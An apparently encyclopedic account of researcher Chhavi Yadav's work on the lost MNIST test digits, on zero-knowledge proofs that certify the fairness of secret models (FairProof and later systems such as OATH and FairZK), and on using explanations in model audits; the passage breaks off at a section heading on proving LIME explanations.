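# Chhavi Yadav on verifiable auditing of machine learning and deep unlearning

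## Who Chhavi Yadav is, and the problem of auditing a secret model

Chhavi Yadav is a machine learning researcher who studies how outsiders can check a model that an organisation keeps secret. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program fits a body of data. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, and similar systems play a part in hiring and criminal justice. The people affected almost never see the weights. In this field, an audit is an outsider's check of whether a model has a stated property, such as fairness. Yadav mainly asks how to audit a model when the model owner, the party that holds the model and answers queries with it, will not show it to anyone and may have a reason to cheat.

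Yadav finished a master's degree in computer science at New York University in May 2019 and later took a doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, under Kamalika Chaudhuri, who works on the foundations of trustworthy machine learning. Yadav announced the successful thesis defence on Bluesky on 30 May 2025. Seven weeks later, Yadav gave a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, *Accountable AI with ZKPs* (2025), and was listed as affiliated with Carnegie Mellon University. As of April 2026, Yadav was a postdoctoral researcher in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department and a fellow of the Simons Institute. Yadav's current interests include the safety of AI agents in practical tasks and child safety. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, which Yadav wrote with Kale, Portnoff and five others, sets out 15 open problems in child safety.

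### The lost MNIST digits

*Cold Case*, the first well-known paper by Yadav, grew out of Yadav's master's thesis, Yadav (2019), and did not concern secrecy. Yadav was affiliated only with New York University, and the coauthor, Léon Bottou, worked at both New York University and Facebook AI Research.

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits that researchers have used to compare classifiers since the 1990s. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 disappeared. Hundreds of papers reported results on the same 10,000 images, which led many researchers to suspect that methods had become tuned to those particular digits.

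In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt the missing images from the larger archive behind MNIST. They started with old image-resizing code and two paragraphs from 1994 that describe the original processing. At first they could match only a few rebuilt digits to their originals, such as the lightest zero in each set, but they used the grey pixels along the edges of those few to correct the resizing. They then measured the distance between original and rebuilt training images, allowing for small shifts, and ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. The worst pairs exposed the remaining errors. In the finished set, 59,853 of the 60,000 training images line up with their originals, and the other 147 are one pixel off.

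With the test set whole again, they could compare error rates on the familiar digits and the fresh ones:

| Classifier, trained on MNIST | Official 10,000 test digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 (1990s convolutional network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
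| Best ensemble tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every classifier in the table did worse on the fresh digits, though each gap is close to the margin of error. The ranking hardly changed. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places, but they differ too little on either set for that to mean much.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to pairing, which means comparing classifiers on the same digits. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of the 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong, with 40 digits missed only by the first and 10 missed only by the second. The conclusion that the first is worse then holds at 95% confidence, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the uncertainty about the first classifier's own error rate is already half a percentage point either way, too much to tell 2% from 1.7%. Heavy use of a test set therefore makes measured error rates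 unreliable long before it affects the choice between models.

### Community work

Yadav also organises events for the Trustworthy ML Initiative, which researchers from universities and companies set up for people who want machine learning to be fair, explainable, private and robust as well as accurate. The initiative collects teaching resources to help newcomers know where to start in a very large literature, and gives early-career researchers an audience. It began with seminars and added reading groups and mentorship panels in 2022. At its symposium that October, Yadav gave a ten-minute talk on auditing with explanations. In December 2024, Yadav was one of eleven organisers of the Interpretable AI workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The organisers wanted to bring together people who build simple models that people can read directly, such as decision trees and risk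 scores, and researchers who try to work out what happens inside large neural networks.

### The case against taking a secret model on trust

*The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yadav, 2025), a two-page summary for the AAAI conference, divides Yadav's whole research programme into measurement, mitigation and maintenance. The programme starts from the complaint that most technical methods for making models fair, private or explainable are brittle and often fail.

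Measurement means finding out whether a method does what its proponents claim. One such method, influence functions, scores how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Some researchers have proposed paying data suppliers according to these scores, but Yadav, Ruihan Wu and Chaudhuri showed that a dishonest party can feasibly inflate them. In another project, Yadav and coauthors studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that the usual fairness metrics hid unfairness by averaging over groups, and also counted as bias some errors caused by a lack of robustness.

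Maintenance covers repairs to a model after training, for instance when a person asks a company to delete their data. It includes Yadav's work on deep unlearning, which means removing a fact from a language model so that nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain.

Cryptography falls under mitigation, and the argument for it starts from a conflict between regulation and confidentiality. Regulators want models that affect people to be fair and explainable. Yadav cites the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Yadav gives the law only one sentence and does not say which provision requires what, so the legal premise is less precise than the technical argument built on it. Companies keep their models confidential to protect intellectual property and for other legal reasons. A rejected loan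 applicant therefore cannot check the bank's claim that its model is fair. In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Yadav, Roy-Chowdhury and colleagues describe the choice as one between "blind trust" and verification.

Secrecy also makes it easy for a bank to use different models for different customers and treat some of them worse, because nobody outside the bank can check that there is only one model. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) calls this model swapping, and uses the term model uniformity for the missing guarantee that every customer gets the same model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes further versions of this cheating. An owner could make decisions with one model and generate the explanations from a model that looks more acceptable, or could pass an audit and change the model the next day.

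Yadav, Laufer and colleagues point out that an applicant who learns the true reason for a refusal may be able to use it in court to prove discrimination, so even an ordinary bank gains from an explanation that nobody can contest. Neither paper documents a company that has swapped models in this way. Their argument is that companies have an incentive to do so, that earlier researchers have shown related manipulations to be practical, and that an outsider would currently be unlikely to notice.

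### The usual answer: a trusted auditor

The standard remedy is a third-party audit. The auditor assembles a reference dataset, such as a few thousand realistic loan applications, and submits them to the model through its ordinary query interface. The auditor then computes a statistic from the answers, such as the difference in approval rates between men and women.

This approach has several advantages. The auditor needs no access to the weights, so the method works on a model of any type and size. The owner only has to answer queries, which the model already does in normal use. One competent body can do the work for thousands of customers who have neither the time nor the training. An auditor with a large dataset can also measure differences across a whole population, which no customer could detect from a single decision.

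Yadav's objections recur with small variations in the papers and talks. The most serious seems to be that a company could swap the model after the audit. This kind of audit covers only the model that answered the auditor's queries, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the model customers use afterwards. A more careful auditor with a larger dataset would face the same problem.

The verdict also depends on the reference dataset. If an auditor tests a lending model only on applicants with high incomes, the model might approve nearly all of them. The two groups would then have nearly equal approval rates, and the audit would miss a bias against borderline applicants. Better sampling reduces this problem, but customers cannot repeat the audit themselves, so they have to trust the auditor's choice of sample, competence and honesty.

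Leakage is a risk to the model's owner rather than to the customer. Each query and its answer form a labelled example, and with enough of these the auditor can train a copy of the hidden model. Any customer with enough queries could do the same. Cryptography does not remove this risk. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues promise only that their technique leaks nothing beyond what the predictions and explanations already reveal.

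In her slides, Yadav also raises a broader doubt about whether anyone can rigorously audit a model from its answers alone, citing a 2024 paper in which Casper and colleagues argue that such access is insufficient. If they are right, the obvious solution is to let the auditor see the weights, but owners refuse to allow this. Yadav proposes a way to run a computation on the real weights without outsiders seeing them.

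### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The proposal rests on two standard tools from cryptography, which a pack of cards can illustrate. Alice draws a card from an ordinary pack of 52 and lays it face down in front of Bob. He cannot see which card it is, and she can no longer exchange it. To convince Bob that the card is red without turning it over, Alice takes 26 black cards from the rest of the pack and lays them face up. A full pack has exactly 26 black cards, so the face-down card must be red. Bob still doesn't know which red card it is.

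The face-down card is a commitment. In the digital version, the model owner runs the weights, $w$, through a commitment scheme and publishes the resulting string, $com_w$. The scheme must be *hiding*, meaning the string reveals nothing about the weights, and *binding*, meaning the owner cannot find different weights that match the same string.

The 26 black cards are a zero-knowledge proof, a proof that a computation on secret data came out as stated, which reveals nothing else about the data. It involves a prover, here the model owner, and a verifier, here the customer. Both know a procedure $P$ that outputs 1 when some check succeeds, and the prover wants to show that $P(w)=1$ for a secret $w$. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues list the properties that such a protocol must have:

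- *Completeness*: if the check does succeed, an honest prover can convince an honest verifier. When the hidden card is red, Alice can always find 26 black ones.
- *Soundness*: if the check fails, a dishonest prover cannot convince an honest verifier, whatever tricks she tries, except with negligible probability. When the hidden card is black, only 25 black cards are left in the pack.
- *Zero knowledge*: even a verifier who breaks the rules learns nothing about $w$ except that $P(w)=1$. The same 26 black cards appear on the table whichever red card lies face down.

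Alice cannot cheat with an honest pack, while a digital prover has a minute chance of cheating successfully. However, Alice and Bob have to sit at the same table, whereas modern proofs can be non-interactive and succinct, so the owner sends one short file and the customer checks it alone.

Together, the two tools work as follows. Before it serves any customers, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The model's general design can be public, but not the weights. A customer then sends an application. The bank returns its prediction, a statement about the model's behaviour on that application (a fairness score in FairProof, an explanation in ExpProof) and a proof that it computed the statement correctly from the committed weights. The customer's software checks the proof against the published commitment without access to the weights.

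Here the owner states the value of a property and has to prove it, whereas a third-party auditor estimates it from outside. The published commitment prevents the owner from swapping models, because a proof made with other weights will not match it. This protection holds only if every customer checks against the same commitment. A bank that secretly gave each customer a different one could still use different models for different customers. A bank that retrains its model must also publish a new commitment, since the old one does not cover the new weights.

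### What a valid proof establishes

When a proof passes, the customer knows that the owner carried out a stated computation correctly on the committed model. This guarantee is strong because it does not depend on the honesty of the owner or an auditor, but it covers only the computation. Someone has to decide, before any cryptography begins, whether that computation captures what people mean by fairness. A proof that the model scored badly on a fairness measure is just as valid as a proof that it scored well, so the customer has to read the score as well as check the proof. The proof also does not cover a loan officer's decision to overrule the model.

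Zero-knowledge proofs are one of several approaches to giving third parties trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss this problem. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the programme included zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing, which relies on protected hardware, and recomputation, in which a checker reruns part of the work.

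A classic theorem from 1991 shows that zero-knowledge proofs are possible for any statement in the class NP, which is roughly any statement a computer can check quickly given the right evidence. The main obstacle is the computation needed to generate the proofs, which Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues concede is often large even for moderately complex statements. A fairness test that runs easily on an ordinary computer may be far too slow to prove, so they designed a new test around what a proof system can handle.

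## FairProof: proving that a secret model treats similar people alike

The fairness score that FairProof sends with each prediction is a distance. If the customer's other details changed by less than that distance, the prediction would stay the same, whatever the customer's race or gender. Yadav designed the system with Chaudhuri, Amrita Roy Chowdhury (also at San Diego) and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer at Stanford. They won a best paper award for it at a privacy workshop at the 2024 ICLR conference.

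### Local individual fairness

Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed in 2012, is the principle that similar people should get the same treatment. FairProof applies it locally, to one person at a time. Let $f$ be the model and $x^*$ the customer's application, and split its features into the sensitive ones, $S$, and the rest. The model is $\epsilon$-individually fair at $x^*$ if

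$$\text{for every } x:\quad \lVert x_{\setminus S}-x^*_{\setminus S}\rVert_2\le\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)=f(x^*)$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, measured without the sensitive features, so a man and a woman with identical finances are at distance zero. The largest $\epsilon$ that satisfies the condition is the model's true fairness value for that customer. The certificate is a lower bound on that value.

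Yadav and colleagues standardise every feature, so $\epsilon$ is measured in standard deviations. A certificate of $\epsilon = 0.25$ covers anyone who differs from the customer by a quarter of a standard deviation in one feature, or by an eighth in each of four features.

This definition needs no reference dataset, and it applies to a finished model however the owner trained it. But a bank that refuses everybody gets an unlimited certificate, because its answer never changes. A model that ignores gender completely still gets a low certificate for any applicant near the cut-off, because the definition counts every change of answer within the radius, including those unrelated to gender. A low certificate is therefore poor evidence of discrimination. Features that stand in for a sensitive one, such as postcode, which often tracks race, also count in full towards the distance, so two applicants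 who differ only in race and postcode may not qualify as similar.

### Finding the nearest change of answer

To compute the certificate, the owner fixes the sensitive features at one value, say "female", and calculates how far the remaining features can move in any direction before the model's answer changes. Finding this distance, or radius, is the standard robustness problem, for which good algorithms already existed. The owner repeats the calculation for every possible value of the sensitive features and reports the smallest radius. If the radius is 0.40 with gender set to "male" and 0.25 with gender set to "female", the certificate is 0.25. With several sensitive features, each combination of values needs its own search, so two genders and five racial categories would need ten.

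FairProof handles fully connected networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and passes that input along; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. All inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides, called facets, and within each region the network is a linear function. A network with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units has at most $2^6=64$ patterns, but each extra unit can double that number, so searching every region soon becomes impractical.

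GeoCert, an algorithm that Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis published in 2019, instead searches outward from the applicant. It measures the distance from the applicant to each facet of the applicant's own region, puts the facets in a queue ordered by distance, and takes the nearest. If that facet lies on the decision boundary, where the scores for "approve" and "refuse" are equal, the search ends and returns the facet's distance. Otherwise GeoCert examines the region on the other side, adds its new facets to the queue and again takes the nearest.

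The exact distance to a facet requires an optimisation solver, and proving in zero knowledge that a solver ran correctly is very expensive. Yadav and colleagues replaced it with the distance to the hyperplane on which the facet lies, meaning the flat surface extended without limit. For a hyperplane $a^\top x=b$ this takes only simple arithmetic:

$$d=\frac{|b-a^\top x^*|}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

Suppose that in two dimensions a facet lies on a vertical line 0.3 to the right of the applicant, and the facet's lowest point is 0.4 above the applicant. The nearest point of the facet is 0.5 away, while the line is 0.3 away. Since a facet is always part of its hyperplane, the substitute distance, which is measured to the hyperplane, can be too short but never too long.

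The shorter distances can change the order in which GeoCert searches the facets, but they can't make it miss a nearby boundary. The straight path from the applicant to the true nearest boundary crosses a series of facets. Each has a substitute distance no greater than the length of that path, so GeoCert takes all of them from the queue before anything further away. The certificate is therefore a lower bound, and the model may be fairer than it indicates. Yadav and colleagues do not report how far the certificate falls below the model's actual fairness in practice.

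### Proving the search

FairProof's proofs cover only the regions that GeoCert visits, which avoids constructing every region of the network for every customer. Before deployment, the owner commits to the weights and stores one representative point for each region and each facet. This takes time exponential in the number of units, but it happens only once. The owner can also prepare parts of the later proofs at this stage.

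For each query, and for each value of the sensitive features, the owner then proves five things:

1. The search began in the region that contains the application, and that region comes from the committed weights.
2. Every distance follows the formula above.
3. Each newly opened region really does adjoin the previous one. The on-off patterns of neighbouring regions differ in exactly one unit, so the proof compares the patterns and confirms that the regions share the facet.
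4. The last facet lies on the decision boundary and the earlier ones do not. For a yes-or-no model, the owner evaluates both scores at the facet's stored point and shows whether they are equal.
5. At each step, the search took the nearest facet in the queue. Proof systems handle arithmetic and have no built-in queues, so the owner simply proves that the chosen distance was the smallest on the list.

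Without the fifth check, a bank could skip a nearby boundary and report a more distant one. Finally, the owner proves that the certificate is no larger than any of the radii, and that the prediction is the label the committed model scores highest.

The proof leaks one fact about the secret model, the number of facets the search traversed. The customer also learns the certificate, which roughly measures how close the application came to a different answer. That information would help anyone trying to copy the model, and a bare approval or refusal does not contain it.

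### A gap in the printed algorithms

Suppose the model approves a man but would refuse a woman whose application is otherwise identical. The two applicants are at distance zero, so the condition fails at every radius and the man's certificate should be 0. The algorithms in the paper's appendix have no step that would produce this result.

With gender set to "female", GeoCert starts from a point where the answer is "refuse" and measures the distance to "approve". If that distance is 0.25 and the search with gender set to "male" returns 0.40, the reported certificate is 0.25, even though the applicant's result depends on gender alone. Fixing the sensitive features and taking the smallest radius is valid only if every version of the applicant gets the same label, but the final inference check covers only the version the customer submitted. The appendix defines soundness in a way that rules out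 such a certificate, but the supporting lemmas treat the five checks one at a time, and none of them compares labels between versions.

The repair seems to need little extra computation. The owner could run the inference check once for each value of the sensitive features and report 0 if any label differed. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, uses this comparison as a separate test. The owner proves that the model gives the same answer to each real query and to a copy in which only the sensitive feature has changed.

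### Tests on small networks

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three standard datasets. They chose gender as the sensitive feature for Adult, which concerns income, and Default Credit, which concerns loan defaults. For German Credit, which contains loan applications, they used foreign-worker status. All the networks were tiny, with two hidden layers. The Adult network with layers of 8 and 2 units has 130 parameters. The figures below are averages over 100 random test points, on an Intel i9 processor without parallel computation.

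| Dataset | Hidden layers | Minutes per proof, online | Minutes, prepared offline | Facets traversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2, 4 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 13 |
| German Credit | 4, 2 | 4.90 | 3.61 | 40 |
| Default Credit | 2, 4 | 2.08 | 1.11 | 25 |
| Default Credit | 4, 2 | 3.52 | 2.31 | 28 |
| Adult | 4, 2 | 3.94 | 1.72 | 41 |
| Adult | 8, 2 | 3.94 | 1.34 | 38 |

The paper's headline figures, about 1.17 minutes and 43.5 KB per certificate, come from its fastest model, which was trained on German Credit. The slowest model was trained on the same dataset and took four times as long. Customers can verify a certificate in seconds.

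Proving time depends mostly on the number of facets, each of which takes between five and eight seconds of online work. The boundary check takes the longest because it runs at every facet and involves comparisons, which are slow to prove. At the speed of the Adult models, a bank with 1,000 applicants a day would need about 66 hours of computing for each day's certificates, though it could spread the work over several machines.

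Yadav and colleagues also tested whether the certificate distinguishes fair models from unfair ones. They trained the fair models with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and the unfair ones without it, because earlier work had found that overfitted models tend to be less fair. The unfair models had consistently lower certificates on 100 test points.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Weight decay makes a network smoother, which tends to move its decision boundaries away from the data. That raises the certificate whether or not gender affects the decision. A more convincing test would have compared models that used the sensitive feature to different degrees.

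Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the number of facets may make FairProof impractical for very large models, and suggest verifying only the final layers. FairProof would then measure distance between the network's internal representations of applicants, and someone would have to show that applicants with close representations are also similar in the ordinary sense.

### Faster proofs of group fairness

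Later systems run on much larger networks, but they prove group fairness, which compares rates across a population, rather than individual fairness. The simplest version of group fairness, demographic parity, requires the approval rates of two groups to differ by no more than a chosen threshold. A model can meet this requirement and still treat individuals badly. Rathi and colleagues describe a lender that approves equal shares of two groups but picks the most creditworthy applicants from one and the least creditworthy from the other.

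*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) certifies group fairness on the decisions that real customers receive. The owner commits to a model and proves that it meets a fairness threshold on a calibration dataset. The owner then answers queries at almost normal speed, without a zero-knowledge proof for each one. The customer sends an auditor a commitment to the query and the answer. Later, the owner proves to the auditor that the approval rates over all recorded queries meet the threshold and that a random sample of the records is genuine.

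The sample can be small because an owner has to falsify many records to change a rate. To shift the measured gap between the groups by $\delta$, the owner must falsify at least a share $\delta/2$ of one group's records. If the auditor samples $\nu$ records from each group, the probability that the owner escapes is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

Franzese and colleagues check 7,600 records, half from each group. An owner who hides one percentage point of unfairness has about a five in a billion chance of escaping detection. For a quarter of a point, the chance is below 1%. The sample size is the same for ten thousand queries as for a million.

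With OATH, a customer waits 0.23 seconds on a 130-parameter network of the kind FairProof used for Adult, against 236 seconds with FairProof. Franzese and colleagues put the total speedup over a million queries at 1,343 times. They took FairProof's times from the original paper, which used a different computer, and counted its offline work again for every query, although Yadav and colleagues describe that work as done once. The offline work takes only a quarter of FairProof's total time, so OATH would still be much faster without it. For a network of 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate an average of 9.7 seconds of offline work per query, based on the published speed of another proof system.

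OATH is this fast partly because it brings back the auditor. The customer gets no proof about their own decision, and the guarantee assumes that the auditor does not collude with the owner and that neither invents customers. The published version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2025), emphasises its advantage over certificates based on a fixed dataset, which become unreliable if the customers change or the owner cheats after certification.

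FairZK, from Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoids running the model on individual records altogether. The owner proves a score computed from the secret weights and a few public statistics about the population, such as how far the average of each feature differs between two groups. For logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, the score is

$$\tfrac14\,|\langle w,\delta_x\rangle|+\tfrac12\,\langle |w|,\Delta_x\rangle$$

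Here $w$ is the list of weights, $\delta_x$ holds the differences between the group averages, and $\Delta_x$ holds the largest deviation of each feature from its group's average. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The score is high when the model has large weights on features that separate the groups or vary widely within them. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues carry a similar bound through each layer.

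FairZK proved the fairness score of a 47-million-parameter network in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop. In tests on smaller models, it was between 3.1 and 1,789 times faster than proving each prediction separately, and on small neural networks it was roughly 11 to 13 times faster than the researchers' own implementation of OATH. The paper does not compare FairZK with FairProof because the two prove different kinds of fairness. The proof for the largest network is more than a gigabyte, which the paper attributes to its choice of commitment scheme.

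A bigger weakness is that the score can be far too high. It is an upper bound on the gap between two approval rates, and that gap can never exceed 1, but the score was far above 1 for the neural networks that Zhang and colleagues measured. On the Adult dataset, three networks with true gaps of 0.138, 0.095 and 0.007 scored 98.4, 57.0 and 54.8. The scores rank the networks correctly, but the second and third are almost equal even though the second network's gap is more than ten times the third's. A regulator could use the score to compare networks of the same design, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but not to set a meaningful limit on discrimination.

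### Proofs for language models

Researchers have made faster progress on proofs of inference, which establish only that a committed model produced a given output. In 2024, the zkLLM system could prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove an inference by the smaller Llama-2-7B, and that checking the proof takes 2.4 seconds.

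By November 2026, the largest model with a practical zero-knowledge proof of inference appears to have been Llama 4 Maverick. It has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token, or word fragment. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes FlashProve, the Anthropic system that produces the proof. On a single H100 graphics processor, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second when processing 24 stretches of text together, or roughly nine seconds for each stretch of 1,024 tokens. The proof hides the weights and takes up about 19 MB.

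By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one output token, the model's top choice after the stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. The proof applies to a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic. This version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. An owner who wanted the proof to cover what customers receive would have to serve the converted version.

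Solberg's system, Sable, proves an entire reply, including the random choices used to generate it. It took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, using one graphics processor. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters.

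OATH can benefit directly from these advances, because it accepts any proof of inference as a component and needs only a fixed number of these proofs. FairProof gains much less, since most of its computation goes into searching the regions around an applicant. GeoCert also requires a network that is linear within each region, so it cannot handle the attention layers of a language model. Even with a suitable search algorithm, someone would still have to define a distance between two texts that captures whether the people they describe are similar.

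## XAudit and ExpProof: explanations as evidence in an audit

A local explanation gives the reason for a model's prediction on one input. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that a smaller existing debt would have led to approval. Two years before FairProof appeared, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied in *XAudit* whether such explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor must make to a secret model. In the worst case, the auditor needs anywhere from one query to as many as without explanations, depending on the model and the type of explanation. The three researchers published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

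### Auditing for feature sensitivity

The auditor and the model owner first agree on an explanation method. The auditor knows what type of model the owner has, such as a decision tree, but not its contents. In each round, the auditor submits an input, which may describe an invented person, and the owner returns the model's label and an explanation. The auditor then either gives a verdict or submits another query. The number of queries before the verdict is the audit's query complexity.

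The audit concerns one feature, such as gender or postcode. Two inputs that differ only in that feature form a pair, and the pair is *responsive* if the model labels them differently. A model is sensitive to the feature if any responsive pair exists. Its score, $s(h)$, is the share of all pairs that are responsive. An $(\epsilon,\delta)$-auditor answers "Yes" (sensitive) or "No" and satisfies two conditions for every model $h$ of the agreed type:

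$$s(h)>\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr(\text{Yes})\ge 1-\delta,\qquad\qquad s(h)=0\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr(\text{No})=1$$

The auditor must never flag an insensitive model and must nearly always flag a clearly sensitive one. There is no guarantee for a model whose sensitivity is between 0 and $\epsilon$, because a limited number of queries can miss very rare responsive pairs.

The simplest auditor ignores explanations and tries random pairs. If 1% of pairs are responsive, 299 pairs (598 queries) give a 95% chance of finding one. Yadav and colleagues compare this with auditors that use explanations:

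| Model | Explanation | Queries in the worst case (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None, random pairs | $\frac1\epsilon\log\frac1\delta$ |
| Linear classifier, $d$ features | None | $d\log\frac1\epsilon$ |
| Linear classifier, $d$ features | Anchors | $d\log\frac{2C}\epsilon$, where $C$ depends only on $d$ |
| Linear classifier | Counterfactuals | exactly 1 |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | number of nodes |

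### Why one counterfactual is enough

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and chooses a label by the sign of the total. It ignores a feature exactly when that feature's weight is zero. A counterfactual explanation for a query is the closest input that the model labels differently. The boundary between the two labels is flat, so the shortest path to it is perpendicular to the boundary and runs along the direction of the weights. Subtracting the counterfactual from the query therefore gives a multiple of the weights.

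Suppose the weights are $(3,0,4)$, the offset is zero and the auditor submits $(3,5,4)$. The weighted sum is $9+0+16=25$, so the label is positive. The nearest boundary point is $(0,5,0)$, and the counterfactual lies just beyond it. The input minus the counterfactual is therefore $(3,0,4)$, scaled up very slightly. Because only the second entry is zero, the auditor can tell from this one counterfactual that the model ignores the second feature and uses the other two.

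This works only if the counterfactual may change any feature. Some systems look only for changes the customer could make, and a bank that never suggests a change of gender would show a zero for gender even if its model used it. The auditor also answers "Yes" for any nonzero weight, however small, and ordinary training rarely produces a weight of exactly zero, so the relative size of the weight, which the counterfactual also reveals, would be more useful in practice than the yes-or-no answer.

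### Anchors and decision trees

An anchor explanation is a box around the input, such as "age 40 to 50 and income 20,000 to 30,000", within which the model almost always gives the same label. The auditor can pick points inside the box and treat them as labelled examples without querying the model. Yadav and colleagues feed these points to an existing algorithm that learns a linear classifier by narrowing down the possible weights.

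In the worst case, an anchor is truthful but its extra points give the auditor no new information. This happens when the offset is zero and the anchor covers only positive multiples of the query, which always have the same label as the query. More typical anchors helped considerably. On the Adult income dataset, the auditor reached a lower error with fewer than half the queries. Yadav and colleagues simulated these anchors by drawing a box of fixed size around each query and keeping up to 30 points with the query's label, so anchors from a real explanation system might save fewer queries.

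For a decision tree, the explanation is the list of tests that the input passed through. If the feature appears in the list, the auditor answers "Yes". Otherwise, the auditor picks one of the tests at random and changes the input so that it takes the other branch. Yadav and colleagues ran this auditor 1,000 times on each tree. The feature they checked was gender in Adult and Credit Default, and the type of wilderness area in Covertype, a forest dataset.

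| Dataset | Tree depth | Nodes | Nodes that test the feature | Average queries with explanations | Average queries, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult | 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype | 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit Default | 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit Default | 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

Every tree in this experiment used the feature, so the averages measure how quickly the auditor detects that use. Confirming that a tree never uses the feature takes far longer, because the auditor has to see every path, and a tree with 1,158 nodes has nearly 580 paths.

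The tree auditor also seems to break the rule against false accusations. It answers "Yes" as soon as the feature appears on a path, but a tree can test gender and then give the same label on both branches. If the tree uses gender nowhere else, it has no responsive pairs, so the correct verdict is "No". The auditor could avoid this by looking for a responsive pair before answering.

For other models, Yadav and colleagues offer a general method based on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples it learns from. The auditor keeps track of every model that fits the answers so far and asks the question guaranteed to eliminate the most of them, whatever the answer. The audit can stop once all the remaining models would get the same verdict, even if the auditor cannot tell which of them it is auditing.

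The recipe covers only properties that depend on a model's answers. Yadav and colleagues exclude data deletion from their methods because a model trained with somebody's data might answer every query exactly like one trained without it.

### If the owner lies

All these results assume that the owner returns the model's true labels and explanations. Yadav and colleagues concede that an auditor cannot detect an owner who answers every query from a different model. They suggest that the owner might give the real model to a trusted third party to answer the queries.

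Yadav and colleagues also consider an owner who gives true labels but false explanations. To check a counterfactual, the auditor can confirm that its label differs and then sample points closer to the original input. A closer point with a different label shows that the explanation is false, but failing to find one proves little. To check an anchor, the auditor can sample points from the box and see how many share the label. By the bound in the paper, estimating that share to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 738 queries. If 5% of pairs are responsive, random testing finds one with 95% confidence in 118 queries. An auditor who expects lies should therefore ignore the anchors and test random pairs, as Yadav and colleagues recommend.

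Honest explanations create a different problem because they reveal the model. In the linear example, the counterfactual lies almost on the boundary, and its difference from the input gives the boundary's direction, so one answer is enough to copy the classifier. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient auditor has to learn part of the hidden model, and they propose zero-knowledge proofs as a remedy. Explanations can also help an ordinary thief. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes Autolycus, an attack that copies models by using explanations to choose which features to vary in the next queries.

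Bordt, Finck and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). Engineers debugging their own model want an accurate explanation, but a bank wants one that nobody can contest. The bank can often find one without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision.

The bank can choose the explanation method, for example. For the same person and the same model, one popular method, SHAP, attributed a large role to the first feature, while another, DiCE, gave the most weight to the ninth. On German Credit, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The bank can also choose between models that make nearly the same decisions. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) agreed on 94% of predictions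 but could give different explanations even for those.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner needs query access even to check that explanations match the model. They argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. XAudit's calculations for anchors support this argument when the model's owner may be lying. When the owner is honest, the single-query result is a clear counterexample to their claim that explanations are useless to an examiner with query access. The value of explanations in an audit therefore depends largely on whether the auditor can easily verify that they are genuine.

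Customers could pool their explanations and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, proved that this can take a very large number of queries, especially when the model has many features.

### Proving a LIME explanation

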